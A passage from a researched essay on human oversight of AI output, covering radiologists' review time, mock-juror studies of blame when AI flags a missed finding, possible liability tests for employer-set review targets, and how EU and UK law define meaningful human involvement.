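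After subtracting 90 minutes for telephone calls, breaks and meetings, an ordinary radiologist has 0.86 seconds per image. The Florida radiologist spent about a third less time than that, which is fast but not extremely so. But the same calculation gives almost ten minutes per scan, and the Florida radiologist read two scans in six and a half minutes. Neither comparison is exact, because scans of the head and neck are usually quicker to read than scans of the abdomen.

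Seconds per image is a poor measure because the number of images depends on how thinly the scanner slices the body. A scan covering 300 mm of the body produces 300 images if the slices are 1 mm thick, but only 60 if they are 5 mm thick. A radiologist who reads the scan in five minutes therefore spends one second per image with the thin slices and five seconds with the thick ones.

Radiologists also don't give each image equal time. Raskin compares reading a CT scan to watching a film, because the reader scrolls through the images looking for a spot that stands out. The radiologist in the Florida case could have spent a quarter of a second on each of 600 images and still had 2.6 seconds for each of the other 91. A log of the time spent on each image would be better evidence than an average, because it could show whether the reader paused where the bleeding was visible.

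Research on expert perception supports part of this defence. In one experiment, radiologists saw stacks of 26 prostate images for about 50 milliseconds per image and could tell abnormal stacks from normal ones better than chance. But patients need far greater accuracy than that, and readers generally have to look straight at an abnormality for at least half a second to a second to recognise it.

A more basic weakness of the workload calculation is that it estimates how fast radiologists work from what they bill and doesn't measure what they miss. *The ins and outs of errors in oncology imaging* gives some reason to suspect that the usual pace is unsafe. In its survey of 35 radiologists in southern France, 80% read more than 20 CT scans in a four-hour shift. It also cites research in which errors rose significantly when radiologists read more than 20 scans of the chest, abdomen and pelvis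 a day.

In a 2024 paper described by Health Imaging, Sagar Kulkarni and colleagues overstate the opposite case, arguing that the time a radiologist spends per image "has no bearing on the quality" of care. In the small 2015 experiment, the same radiologists missed more when they read at twice their normal speed, though the claim may be roughly true when comparing a naturally fast radiologist with a slow one. The more useful comparison for a jury is therefore between the radiologist's time on the disputed scan and their own usual time for similar scans, both of which a log could supply.

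Kulkarni and colleagues argue more convincingly that jurors have no standard for judging reading times. Hindsight adds to the problem, because an expert who knows that a scan led to a lawsuit will search it harder than anyone would on an ordinary shift. Lawyers also ask for the log only after something has gone wrong. Suppose a radiologist reads one CT scan in five in under five minutes. If speed made no difference to accuracy, one in five of their misses would still come from those quick readings. A single miss on a quick reading is therefore weak evidence that haste caused the error, and the jury would need to know how often the radiologist's other quick readings were wrong.

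Raskin notes that the American College of Radiology sets no minimum reading time per image. It also says that its practice parameters are not intended to establish a legal standard of care, though Raskin reports that courts have mostly let juries hear such guidelines as relevant evidence. He advises radiologists to be ready to show jurors how they scroll through a scan.

### How mock jurors assign blame

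The log may also show that an AI system flagged the abnormality the radiologist missed. Michael Bernstein, a psychologist at Brown University, and his colleagues tested how this affects jurors in an experiment published in *NEJM AI* in 2025. They asked 652 members of the public to judge a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed, and another 682 to judge one who had missed a cancer. Each group read one of five versions of the case, then decided whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. The table gives the share who sided with the patient, from AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*

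| What jurors read | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it, and 1% of its all-clears are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI flagged it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI flagged it, and 50% of its flags are wrong | 48.8% | 73.1% |

Jurors blamed radiologists more when the AI had flagged what they missed. When the AI had missed it too, they blamed them about as much as when no AI was used. Telling jurors about the AI's error rates reduced blame considerably in the brain bleed case, but the reductions in the cancer case could have been due to chance. In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, Bernstein suggests that people tend to assume AI gets everything right until they learn otherwise.

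Jurors could also misread those error rates. If half the AI's flags are wrong, a flagged scan still has an even chance of showing a brain bleed, which is a strong reason to look again. The 1% error rate among all-clears, which lawyers in document review call elusion, depends heavily on how common bleeds are. If ten scans in 1,000 show a bleed, software that never flags anything is also wrong in only 1% of its all-clears.

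In March 2026, Bernstein and his colleagues published a second experiment in *Nature Health* on whether the way radiologists use AI affects blame. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) describes the case. A 50-year-old patient had symptoms of a stroke, the AI flagged the CT scan as abnormal, and the radiologist reported no bleeding. The patient then received a clot-dissolving drug, which worsened the bleeding and caused permanent brain damage.

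The 282 participants read one of two versions. In one, the radiologist looked at the scan once, after the AI had flagged it. In the other, the radiologist looked once without the AI and again after seeing its flag. The mistake and the injury were the same in both, but 106 of 142 participants (75%) found a breach when the radiologist looked once, compared with 74 of 140 (53%) when the radiologist looked twice. The plausible range for the difference is about 11 to 33 percentage points.

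The second figure is close to the 56% in the first experiment when no AI was used. Jurors probably saw the radiologist's first, unaided look as a sign of effort. Under their instructions, they had to decide whether the radiologist had used "the level of care, skill, and knowledge ordinarily used by radiologists", wording that encourages them to judge the process as well as the result. Carey, in *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?*, suggests instead that jurors punished doctors who seemed to rubber-stamp the AI, but the radiologist overruled the AI in both versions of the case.

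These percentages don't predict how often patients would win in court. Participants read a short description online and answered alone, without seeing the scan, hearing experts or facing the injured person. They judged only breach, whereas a real jury must also decide whether the breach caused the injury. Most lawsuits also settle before a jury hears them.

Discussion among jurors could shrink or enlarge the difference. If six jurors each had the odds from the second experiment, at least four would initially favour the patient in 82% of juries after one look and 40% after two. Juries often reach the verdict that most of their members favoured at the start, so a moderate difference between individuals could become a large one between verdicts. Neither experiment varied how long the radiologist had spent on the scan or mentioned a volume target, so they don't show how jurors would react to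 an audit log.

### A second look takes time

Bernstein and colleagues acknowledge that reading a scan twice may take longer. In the workload calculation above, a radiologist has almost ten minutes for each of 34 scans. Adding a two-minute second look to every scan would cut the day's total to 28. If the employer still expects 34, the radiologist has to shorten the first look, skip the second or stay late. The employer benefits from the extra scans, while the radiologist's conduct looks worse to a jury.

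Taking a second look only when the radiologist and the AI disagree would take much less time, about seven minutes a day if they disagreed on one scan in ten. The remote-reading company vRad uses a similar system, according to Carey. Its AI checks each scan after the radiologist has signed the report, and if the two differ, a second radiologist decides whether to send the case back. But because the AI check comes after signing, the radiologist has no AI draft to save time on dictation, and the treating doctor may already have acted on the report.

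Fear of blame could also push radiologists to accept AI findings they doubt. Grayson Baird, who worked on both experiments, warns in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that if a radiologist wrongly disagrees with AI, "this will be used against you". If radiologists defer to AI for this reason, patients undergo more follow-up tests, which bring anxiety and cost. Health Imaging's *Radiologists who follow AI-based recommendations may be safer from malpractice liability* describes an earlier experiment by Tobia and colleagues, which also found the jury pool surprisingly favourable to doctors' use of AI.

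Agreeing with the AI is therefore quick and relatively safe in court for a radiologist in a hurry, even when the AI has missed something. A radiologist who wants more protection could reopen each scan for a few seconds so that the log shows two readings. The mock jurors had only a written statement that the radiologist had read the scan twice, but a real patient's lawyer could use the log to show that the second reading lasted only a few seconds.

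## How should courts judge a review done at a pace the employer set?

Courts mostly ask what a competent professional would have noticed, and make little allowance for the employer's targets. Several proposals would put more of the responsibility on employers or software companies. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), no court has yet divided responsibility between the organisation using an AI agent and the person who reviews the agent's proposals, so judges still have some choice. The fairest rule is probably to hold reviewers responsible only for errors they could have found in the time allowed, and employers for the rest. But that would work only if employers kept evidence of how their targets affect accuracy.

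### Who absorbs the blame?

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that in automated systems the nearest human operator takes the blame, which protects the system instead. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Operators shut off pumps that would have cooled the reactor, and the press blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, so the operators relied on another reading, which was misleading. Managers had also kept the reactor running for weeks despite problems with a clogged pipe.

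In *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence*, Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024) make a similar argument about medicine. Doctors have to accept or replace the AI's recommendation and may be liable either way, even though they have little control over how the system works. *Artificial intelligence in clinical decision‐making* adds that a lawsuit harms doctors professionally and personally even when their employer pays.

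Disagreeing with the AI can also take longer than agreeing. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) gives the example of a thyroid lump that a doctor considers a harmless cyst but the AI flags as highly suspicious. To overrule the AI, the doctor has to document the reasons and reassure the patient, and may face a lawsuit if the AI was right.

The main objection is that signers may look less carefully if they no longer risk blame, and nobody else can make up for it. The signer may be the only person who looked at the patient's scan, and the manager who set the target never saw it.

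Lawton and colleagues also rely heavily on doctors' inability to tell how an AI system reached its recommendation. A radiologist checking a draft report doesn't need to know that, because the image shows whether the draft is right. But the radiologist may not have enough time to check. Fear of a lawsuit can make a radiologist study the lungs before reading the draft, but it can't add 30 seconds to every film. This is a reason to make the employer responsible for how much time the signer gets, while keeping the signer responsible for how they use it.

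### An invented case

Suppose a hospital radiologist has six hours a day for chest X-rays and a target of 120, or three minutes each. Writing and filing the report take half of that, which leaves 90 seconds to look at the image. The hospital then introduces AI drafts, which save 30 seconds of writing per X-ray. It could raise the target to 144 and still leave 90 seconds for looking, but it sets the target at 180, which reduces the time for looking to 60 seconds.

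One draft omits a lung nodule. The radiologist reads the draft, looks at the image for 60 seconds and signs. Nine months later, the patient has incurable lung cancer that surgeons could have removed at the time of the X-ray. Experts for both sides agree, with a precision that would rarely be possible in a real case, that a competent radiologist would probably have seen the nodule in 90 seconds, but not in 60.

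The Medical Protection Society, which helps doctors defend claims, gives a similar example in *Closing the AI liability gap* (2026). A radiologist misses a lung cancer after being "reassured by the AI review", and the society concludes that both the radiologist and the software company should be liable. The example doesn't involve a volume target, so it doesn't address the hospital's share of liability.

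### Five possible tests

Current law comes closest to an adequate-time test, under which a court asks what a reasonable radiologist with enough time would have seen. Courts allow for sudden emergencies, but a permanent target is not an emergency. Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, would keep the doctor as the accountable decision-maker, and warns that using software designed mainly to speed up work does not excuse a doctor who misses something subtle. US malpractice law holds doctors accountable whether or not they used AI, according to AJMC's *FAQs About AI in Radiology* (2026). Under the adequate-time test, the patient mainly needs experts to say what was visible on the image and whether earlier treatment would have helped. The test's weakness is that the radiologist takes the blame even though the hospital removed the 30 seconds needed to catch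 the error.

Under an allowed-time test, the court would ask what a reasonable radiologist could have seen in 60 seconds. The hospital would be responsible for anything that only a longer look would have revealed. No court appears to have adopted this test, and it has few direct supporters. Browne-Wilkinson came close to supporting it in *Wilsher*, when he preferred to ask whether the hospital was at fault for relying on inexperienced doctors.

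*Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output, offers a simple way to show that a target is too high. Proper review is possible only if:

V × L ≤ C

V is the number of outputs, L is the time a proper review of each one takes, and C is the reviewer time available. In the invented case, 180 X-rays at 150 seconds each take seven and a half hours, but the radiologist has six. The paper also cites evidence from patent offices. When examiners had fewer hours for each application after a promotion, they searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid. This pattern fits the idea that hurried reviewers become more lenient, although a promotion may change more than the time available.

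The hospital and the patient would probably disagree about L. The court would also have to apply both halves of the test, because excusing the radiologist without holding the hospital liable would reward the hospital for raising the target.

A minimum-process test would require certain steps, such as opening the image and forming an independent view, which would avoid arguments about how many seconds a review took. Courts already enforce part of this, as in the case of the nurse who failed to check a patient's pulse during the swine flu outbreak. California and Arizona set similar requirements for insurance denials. A log can prove that someone opened an image, but not that they thought independently. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) cites an experiment by Wang and colleagues in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on MRI scans. The researchers attributed 45.5% of the errors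 made with AI assistance to automation bias, so people can look at a scan and still accept the software's mistake.

Under a measured-results test, a court would judge the hospital's whole process by auditing a random sample of reports or planting errors. Courts already consider sampled error rates in disputes over document review, but using them to decide negligence is only a proposal. Price (2025), in *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI*, argues that doctors are poorly prepared to guarantee that AI works safely. He told Michigan Law that someone needs to monitor how well the human and the AI perform together. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) says he also supports auditing random samples. Price is writing about regulation, so applying his ideas to negligence extends his argument.

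The result could depend on what the court compares the hospital with. Suppose its radiologists missed 20 of every 100 nodules before they had AI. The AI drafts omit 25, and the radiologists catch ten of those at the new target, so the finished reports miss 15. At a lower target of 144 X-rays a day, they would have caught five more and missed only ten. The hospital misses fewer nodules than it did before AI, but more than it would with the same software and the lower target. The second comparison is better for judging the target, because in the first the benefit of the software hides the harm from the faster pace. Berz objects more generally that averages can conceal worse care for minorities and patients with rare conditions.

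An employer-pays test would make the hospital compensate patients for any error in a workflow it designed and timed, even if the radiologist was not at fault. Price and Cohen (2024), in *Locating Liability for Medical AI*, propose a narrower version that would make hospitals broadly liable for negligent injuries within their systems. Liability would shift to developers if they withheld the information hospitals need to adapt and monitor the AI. Sundholm (2025) supports common enterprise liability, which holds organisations in a joint undertaking jointly responsible. Lawton and colleagues describe a proposal by Smith and Fotheringham for doctors and software companies to share the risk through insurance.

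The employer-pays test requires the least evidence, since the patient has to prove only the error and the harm it caused. But the hospital would also pay for errors that no reasonable pace could have prevented, which might discourage it from offering a useful service.

| Test | Do courts apply it now? | Who pays for the missed nodule? |
|---|---|---|
| Adequate time | Yes, in roughly this form | The hospital, for the radiologist's negligence, or the radiologist's own insurer |
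| Allowed time | No, only proposed | The hospital, for its target |
| Minimum process | In part | Probably nobody, unless reading the draft first counts as a breach |
| Measured results | Not in negligence claims | The hospital, if the court compares it with a lower target |
| Employer pays | No, only proposed | The hospital, without a finding of fault |

If a patient sues an English hospital, the same organisation would pay under most of these tests. The choice of test matters more to the radiologist, who would be found negligent only under the adequate-time test.

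### What would each side do next year?

After losing under the adequate-time test, the radiologist would want to slow down but might then miss the target. Ordering more CT scans just in case would be easier, but would burden patients and the hospital. The hospital might send the radiologist on a training course and leave the target at 180, because the court had criticised only the individual.

The allowed-time test would give the hospital a reason to time its radiologists before raising a target again. It would also give radiologists a reason to use all the time they were given, and perhaps to exaggerate how much they needed. Under the minimum-process test, the hospital could ask its software supplier to block signatures until the scan had been open for a few seconds. This would stop radiologists from signing reports without opening the scan, but might change little else.

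A hospital that expected courts to use measured results could plant draft reports that omit nodules and compare the share radiologists catch at 144 and 180 X-rays a day. It would also be tempted to plant obvious omissions, which would raise the catch rate. Each radiologist would learn how many they missed, which could help them more than a verdict years later.

If the hospital, as employer, always paid compensation, it could choose the cheapest combination of slower reading, better software and payouts. Radiologists would have less to fear from lawsuits, but a professional regulator could still punish those who signed reports without reading them. That would answer part of the concern that radiologists would take less care if they were not held liable.

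However, liability changes a hospital's behaviour only if patients discover the errors. The higher target produces 36 more reports a day than a target of 144, which at $10 each over 220 days brings in about $80,000 a year. If the faster pace also causes eight extra missed nodules a year and a successful claim costs $400,000, the hospital loses money only when more than one in 40 of those misses leads to a successful claim. Below that rate, even the employer-pays test would leave it with a financial reason to keep the higher target.

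### Who should have to prove what?

The hospital holds most of the evidence, including the target, the staff rota, managers' emails and the log of how long the image was open. The software company may hold the original draft and the version of the model that generated it. The patient may have only the signed report.

English law requires the patient to prove negligence and the harm it caused. Berz notes that courts sometimes shifted the burden of proof to hospitals that knew more than the patient, but have since restricted this. Courts can still draw conclusions from missing evidence. In *Keefe v The Isle of Man Steam Packet* (2010), an employer had failed to carry out compulsory noise measurements, so the court viewed the worker's evidence more favourably.

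A hospital that raises a review target by half without checking accuracy resembles the employer in *Keefe*, which had not measured noise. But the court in *Keefe* could rely on a duty to measure noise, and English hospitals have no equally clear duty to measure what reviewers miss. In *Shawe-Lincoln v Neelakandan* (2012), the court refused to draw a conclusion from a missing call log because there had been no duty to keep it. A legal duty to test the effect of a new target would therefore help patients even if they still bore the burden of proof.

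The European Union's AI Act will require organisations that use high-risk systems to keep automatic logs for at least six months, which could be too short. In the Medical Protection Society's example, doctors found the cancer six months after the missed X-ray. The hospital could delete the log just as the patient learned that something had gone wrong, unless other rules on medical records required the hospital to keep it.

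Shifting the whole burden of proof to the employer would remove its incentive to avoid measuring errors, but could make it pay for errors the target didn't cause. In the example, radiologists miss 15 of every 100 nodules at the higher target and would have missed 10 at the lower one. If the hospital can't show which five patients were harmed by the higher target, it has to compensate all 15. If patients have to prove causation from these statistics alone, the hospital pays nobody, because each patient has only a one-in-three chance of being among the five.

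If each of the 15 received a third of full compensation, the total paid would match the total harm. Berz mentions this kind of proportionate liability as an option, but thinks such a broad change would probably need legislation. A smaller change would be to presume that a target was unreasonable if the employer raised it without measuring the effect. The patient would still have to prove causation. Patients with only statistical evidence would still lose, but the one in the invented case would win because the experts agree about what 90 seconds of review would have revealed.

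*Optimal Medical Liability for AI*, an economic analysis of AI developers' liability, similarly finds that the best rule depends on how well the record separates an AI system's mistakes from other causes, such as the natural course of the disease. The reasoning also applies to employers. The less the record shows about a volume target's effect, the harder it is to make the employer pay for only the harm the target caused.

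Courts should treat an employee's written protest mainly as evidence of what the employer knew. Under the allowed-time test, it could help prove that the hospital knew 60 seconds was too short, especially if the radiologist had written that 144 X-rays a day was the limit. Courts should not treat silence as agreement, because employees who fear dismissal are less likely to complain, and their patients would then have weaker claims. A protest also should not automatically protect the signer. If it did, employees would have a reason to protest every increase in a target, and managers could no longer tell which targets were dangerous.

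### Reform proposals mostly target software

The Medical Protection Society wants the UK to treat AI systems as products subject to strict liability, so that a manufacturer would pay for harm from a defect even if it had been careful. Lawton and colleagues explain that Britain's main product liability law, which dates from 1987, appears not to cover software supplied without hardware. The society has an interest in this reform because it would move some of the cost of claims away from doctors.

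The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, is reviewing product liability and planned to consult on proposals in the second half of 2026. The UK's medicines and devices regulator has asked how manufacturers, healthcare organisations and clinicians should share liability for AI. NHS Resolution, which handles claims against the health service in England, is drafting guidance on AI liability, according to Healthcare Management's *Clinicians 'unfairly exposed' to costly AI negligence claims*.

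EU countries have until December 9, 2026 to adopt new product liability rules that expressly cover software. The rules let courts presume that a product was defective, or that it caused the harm, if technical complexity makes that excessively difficult to prove. The Medical Protection Society expects the rules to apply in Northern Ireland but not in the rest of the UK. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025.

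These rules could help the patient in the invented case sue the company whose software wrote the draft, but a high target is not a defect in the software. If the company instructed radiologists to read the whole image independently, it could argue that the hospital left them no time to do so.

The AI Act comes closer to regulating workload. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) explains that the Act makes the provider responsible for designing a system that people can oversee, and the organisation using it responsible for carrying out that oversight through people with the necessary skills and competence. A patient's lawyer could argue that a skilled radiologist with too little time can't provide effective oversight, though the requirement doesn't set a minimum review time.

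However, the EU has postponed these obligations. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* says they will now apply from December 2027 for one group of high-risk systems and from August 2028 for another. It also says that until late 2027, contracts will largely determine whether human oversight is real. Michelle Mello, a health law scholar, told Stanford HAI that hospitals can use licensing contracts to make AI developers accept a fair share of liability. Radiologists who work as contractors could similarly ask the hospital to cover claims from any day on which it expects them to read more than an agreed number of scans.

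## What does professional review show about human oversight of AI in general?

Professionals who check AI output have training, a licence they could lose and often the original evidence in front of them. If they still miss many errors, human oversight of AI is unlikely to be a strong safeguard where reviewers lack these advantages. People tend to improve an AI's results on tasks they do better than the AI, and to worsen them on tasks they do less well. European and British rules increasingly require "meaningful" human involvement, but they define it by the reviewer's competence and authority, and hardly ever by the time available for review.

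### A favourable test, with limits

In the simulation by Biro and colleagues, doctors missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts, even though they could reread the patient's message in seconds. An official with less training who checks an AI system's welfare benefit decisions would probably do no better on a task of similar difficulty.

Some pressures on professionals are specific to their jobs. A committee that reviews two AI recommendations a week isn't tired from a ten-hour shift and doesn't lose income by slowing down, so it might catch a larger share of errors than a radiologist does.

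Other reviewers have a harder task because they have no source to check the output against. A radiologist can search the scan for a nodule that the draft report omitted. But when software predicts that a borrower won't repay a loan, a bank employee can check only the information that went into the prediction. If the bank refuses the loan, nobody finds out whether the prediction was right, so the employee can't learn from mistakes.

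### Green's case against oversight rules

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021), Ben Green of the University of Michigan argues that many oversight rules assume abilities that people don't have. He examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 emphasise human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input.

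An agency can get around a ban on solely automated decisions by adding an employee who approves everything. Giving the employee real discretion doesn't reliably help. Police in London judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were. American judges often overruled software that estimates a defendant's risk, but frequently to detain people it had recommended for release.

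Green's second objection is that promising a human check makes faulty systems acceptable. The supreme courts of Indiana and Wisconsin allowed risk scores in criminal sentencing, reasoning that judges could decide how much weight to give them. If the score is wrong, the vendor and the agency can blame the judge. Cigna similarly argued in court that because its medical directors used the algorithm, they made the decisions.

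Green wants agencies to justify each algorithm in writing, with evidence that the proposed human check works, and to get public approval before using the algorithm. He would not leave decisions to the software alone.

Defenders of oversight can fairly reply that people can catch gross failures even if they miss subtle ones. For example, a reviewer who sees "plant care" in every list of drugs will realise that the software has broken down. Defenders can also point to an evaluation, cited by Green himself, of a child welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors.

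Oversight rules can also deter companies from leaving humans out of decisions altogether. In August 2026 the Dutch privacy regulator fined Uber €825 million because the company's software had deactivated drivers' accounts without adequate human review, according to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026). The regulator's deputy chair said a human should have reviewed these decisions first. Uber said it would appeal. The fine may persuade other companies to add a reviewer, but it doesn't ensure that the reviewer has enough time to check the decisions.

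Finally, a person who can reverse a decision gives someone who has been wronged a chance to explain. The Maryland doctor whose vitamin D test Cigna refused to cover got his money only because an outside reviewer overruled the company. Green objects that appeals put the burden on people who have already been harmed, and many never appeal.

These are good reasons to keep people involved, but only the one about gross failures concerns accuracy, and gross failures are the easiest errors to see. These reasons don't justify telling patients or the public that a human check makes an AI system's decisions reliable.

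More time would not fix every failure of oversight. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper by the EDPS, the data protection supervisor for EU institutions, describes the algorithm that England's exams regulator used to set grades in 2020. About 40% of students got lower grades than their teachers had predicted. An external group advised the regulator but had no power to change how the algorithm was applied. The EDPS also warns that reviewers may be afraid to overrule a system in case it turns out to be right. It advises organisations to treat a system as if it were acting alone when people rely heavily on its recommendations.

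### When does a person improve on the AI?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people performed 0.64 standard deviations better with AI than without it, but the combination performed 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

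The result depended on which was better to begin with. Where people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46 standard deviations. Where the AI outperformed people, adding a person made its results worse by 0.54. Two tasks from the same set of experiments, with the same design and equally accurate AI, illustrate the difference:

| Share of correct answers | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
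|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. For example, people were only slightly better than chance at spotting fake reviews, so they had little basis for deciding which of the AI's answers to reject.

When a task has two possible answers, a reviewer who overrules the AI either corrects an error or creates one. Review therefore reduces the number of errors only if more than half of the overrides are right.

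The experiments date from January 2020 to June 2023, and about 85% of the results come from tasks in which people chose between fixed options. In the few tasks where people created something, such as a text or an image, people and AI together did slightly better than either alone, though that gain could be due to chance. Editing an AI draft involves both kinds of task, because the doctor writes text and also decides whether each statement is true.

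AI has improved greatly since 2023, so it probably outperforms reviewers at more tasks now. In the German eye-tracking study, readers' edits made the AI's suggestions worse overall. In the document review study of June 2026, a language model found more of the relevant documents than the human team did, but nobody tested whether human corrections would improve its decisions.

Averages also hide differences between reviewers. In another experiment, 140 radiologists assessed chest X-rays with and without AI and rated the probability of each possible abnormality from 0 to 100. After the researchers adjusted for chance variation, the half who benefited most came about 0.5 points closer to the correct probabilities with AI, while the other half moved about 0.4 points further away. For comparison, radiologists' average errors without AI ranged from about 6 to 14 points.

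Years of experience, specialist training in chest imaging and previous use of AI did not predict which radiologists would benefit from AI. Their accuracy without AI was a poor predictor too. A hospital therefore can't use CVs to choose the best people to work with AI, and would have to measure how each of them performs with it.

### What if the AI does better alone?

Suppose an AI system gets 100 of 10,000 decisions wrong. Reviewers correct 40 of those errors but wrongly overrule the AI in 60 other cases, so the finished work contains 120 errors. If all errors were equally harmful, the organisation would do better without the review.

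Errors are rarely all equally serious. If a reviewer corrects 40 missed cancers but introduces 60 errors that lead only to unnecessary follow-up scans, patients might be better off with the review. The AI's record may also stop being a good guide to its performance after a software update or when the hospital starts treating different patients, and somebody has to be able to notice.

Giving people only the parts of a task they do better than the AI may work better than routine sign-off. Only three of the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled divided the work in advance. In those three, people and AI together did better on average than either alone, but the gain could be due to chance. An organisation could also require a second opinion before anyone overrules the AI, which takes extra time only when the reviewer disagrees with it. It could also move reviewers from routine approval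 to appeals and random audits.

Some decisions should perhaps stay with a person even if that makes them somewhat less accurate, because people may have a right to put their case to someone who can respond to it. But an organisation that keeps a reviewer for this reason should say so, and not present the review as a way to reduce errors. California's law on insurance denials is a partial compromise, because a clinician must make any decision to deny care but need not be involved in approving it.

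### How the law defines real involvement

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects. It would apply more clearly to an insurance denial than to a draft X-ray report, which may not be such a decision. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) describes official guidance that human involvement must be more than "a token review", and that the reviewer should have the competence and authority to change the decision.

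The EU's highest court has also made it harder to rely on a nominal human decision-maker. In the SCHUFA case (2023), it ruled that a credit score can be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The score then falls under Article 22 even if a bank employee makes the final choice.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires that people can understand, override and stop a high-risk system. Article 26 requires that the people who oversee it have competence, authority and "necessary support", but neither article limits their workload.

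The EU postponed these duties to December 2027 for listed high-risk uses and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products, partly because the technical standards were late, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025).

The UK rewrote its version of Article 22 in the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, with effect from February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement". The Act doesn't define "meaningful", but organisations must consider how far the decision depends on profiling, and ministers can add detail through regulations.

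The definition matters most for health data. Companies can now make most significant decisions automatically if they inform people and let them challenge the result. With health data, they also need the person's explicit consent, or both a substantial public interest and a contract or law that calls for the decision. A health insurer whose doctors only click "approve" could therefore be acting unlawfully.

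The same Act sets a much weaker test for the intelligence services. The restrictions do not apply to a decision if the process includes "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence" it. A process in which a doctor signs 50 denials in ten seconds would meet this test, because the doctor has the opportunity to reject them.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, published draft criteria for human review of automated decisions in March 2026. Under the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), reviewers should be suitably trained, have the authority to change the decision, and consider the relevant data before the decision takes effect. They should do this for every decision, because spot checks leave the unchecked decisions fully automated. The final guidance was still forthcoming in November 2026, according to the ICO's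 *AdTech 3.0* (2026).

| | Time or workload | Competence | Authority to disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | No | No | No |
| EU guidance on Article 22 | No | Yes | Yes |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | No | Yes | Yes |
| UK Act of 2025 | No | No | No |
| ICO draft criteria | No | Yes | Yes |

The Dutch regulator comes closest to addressing workload. In a 2025 notice reproduced in Privacy-Web's *Consultatie betekenisvolle menselijke tussenkomst bij algoritmische besluitvorming*, it warned that time constraints on the employee can affect the decision, but this warning does not set a workload limit.

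The ICO's demand for a review of every decision could make time pressure worse. An employer with a fixed number of reviewers would have to spread their time across all the cases, leaving less for full checks of a random sample. The draft criteria don't specify how many reviewers an employer would need to do both.

### What an oversight claim should report

Asking organisations whether they check AI output reveals little about how carefully they check it. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) cites a survey in which 84% of organisations using AI said they check its outputs, and only 2% reported no oversight. For example, an insurer could truthfully say that a doctor signs every denial even if its doctors approve them in batches.

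To make the claim testable, an organisation would have to report at least how many items each reviewer handles per hour, what share of known errors reviewers catch, how often they override the AI, and who sets the pace. It would also need to audit a random sample to find out how often the AI is wrong and how often the overrides are right.

Suppose a company says its reviewers handle 60 yes-or-no decisions an hour and override 2% of them. That sounds like active oversight. An audit then finds that the AI is wrong in 4% of cases and that only half of the overrides were right:

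Catch rate = override rate × share of overrides that were right ÷ AI error rate = 2% × 50% ÷ 4% = 25%

The reviewers catch a quarter of the errors but introduce as many new ones as they catch, so 4% of the finished decisions are still wrong. Even if every override had been right, they would have caught only half of the errors.

A reviewer who checks sixty items an hour has at most a minute for each on average. The company should report the spread of review times as well as the average, because a few long reviews can raise the average enough to hide hundreds of instant approvals. It should also report the catch rate separately for omissions and for the most serious errors.

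The company should explain who sets the target, how it pays reviewers, and what happens to those who fall behind or often disagree with the AI. It should also measure the catch rate while reviewers work at their normal pace, because a rate measured at two minutes per item doesn't show how much reviewers catch in one minute.
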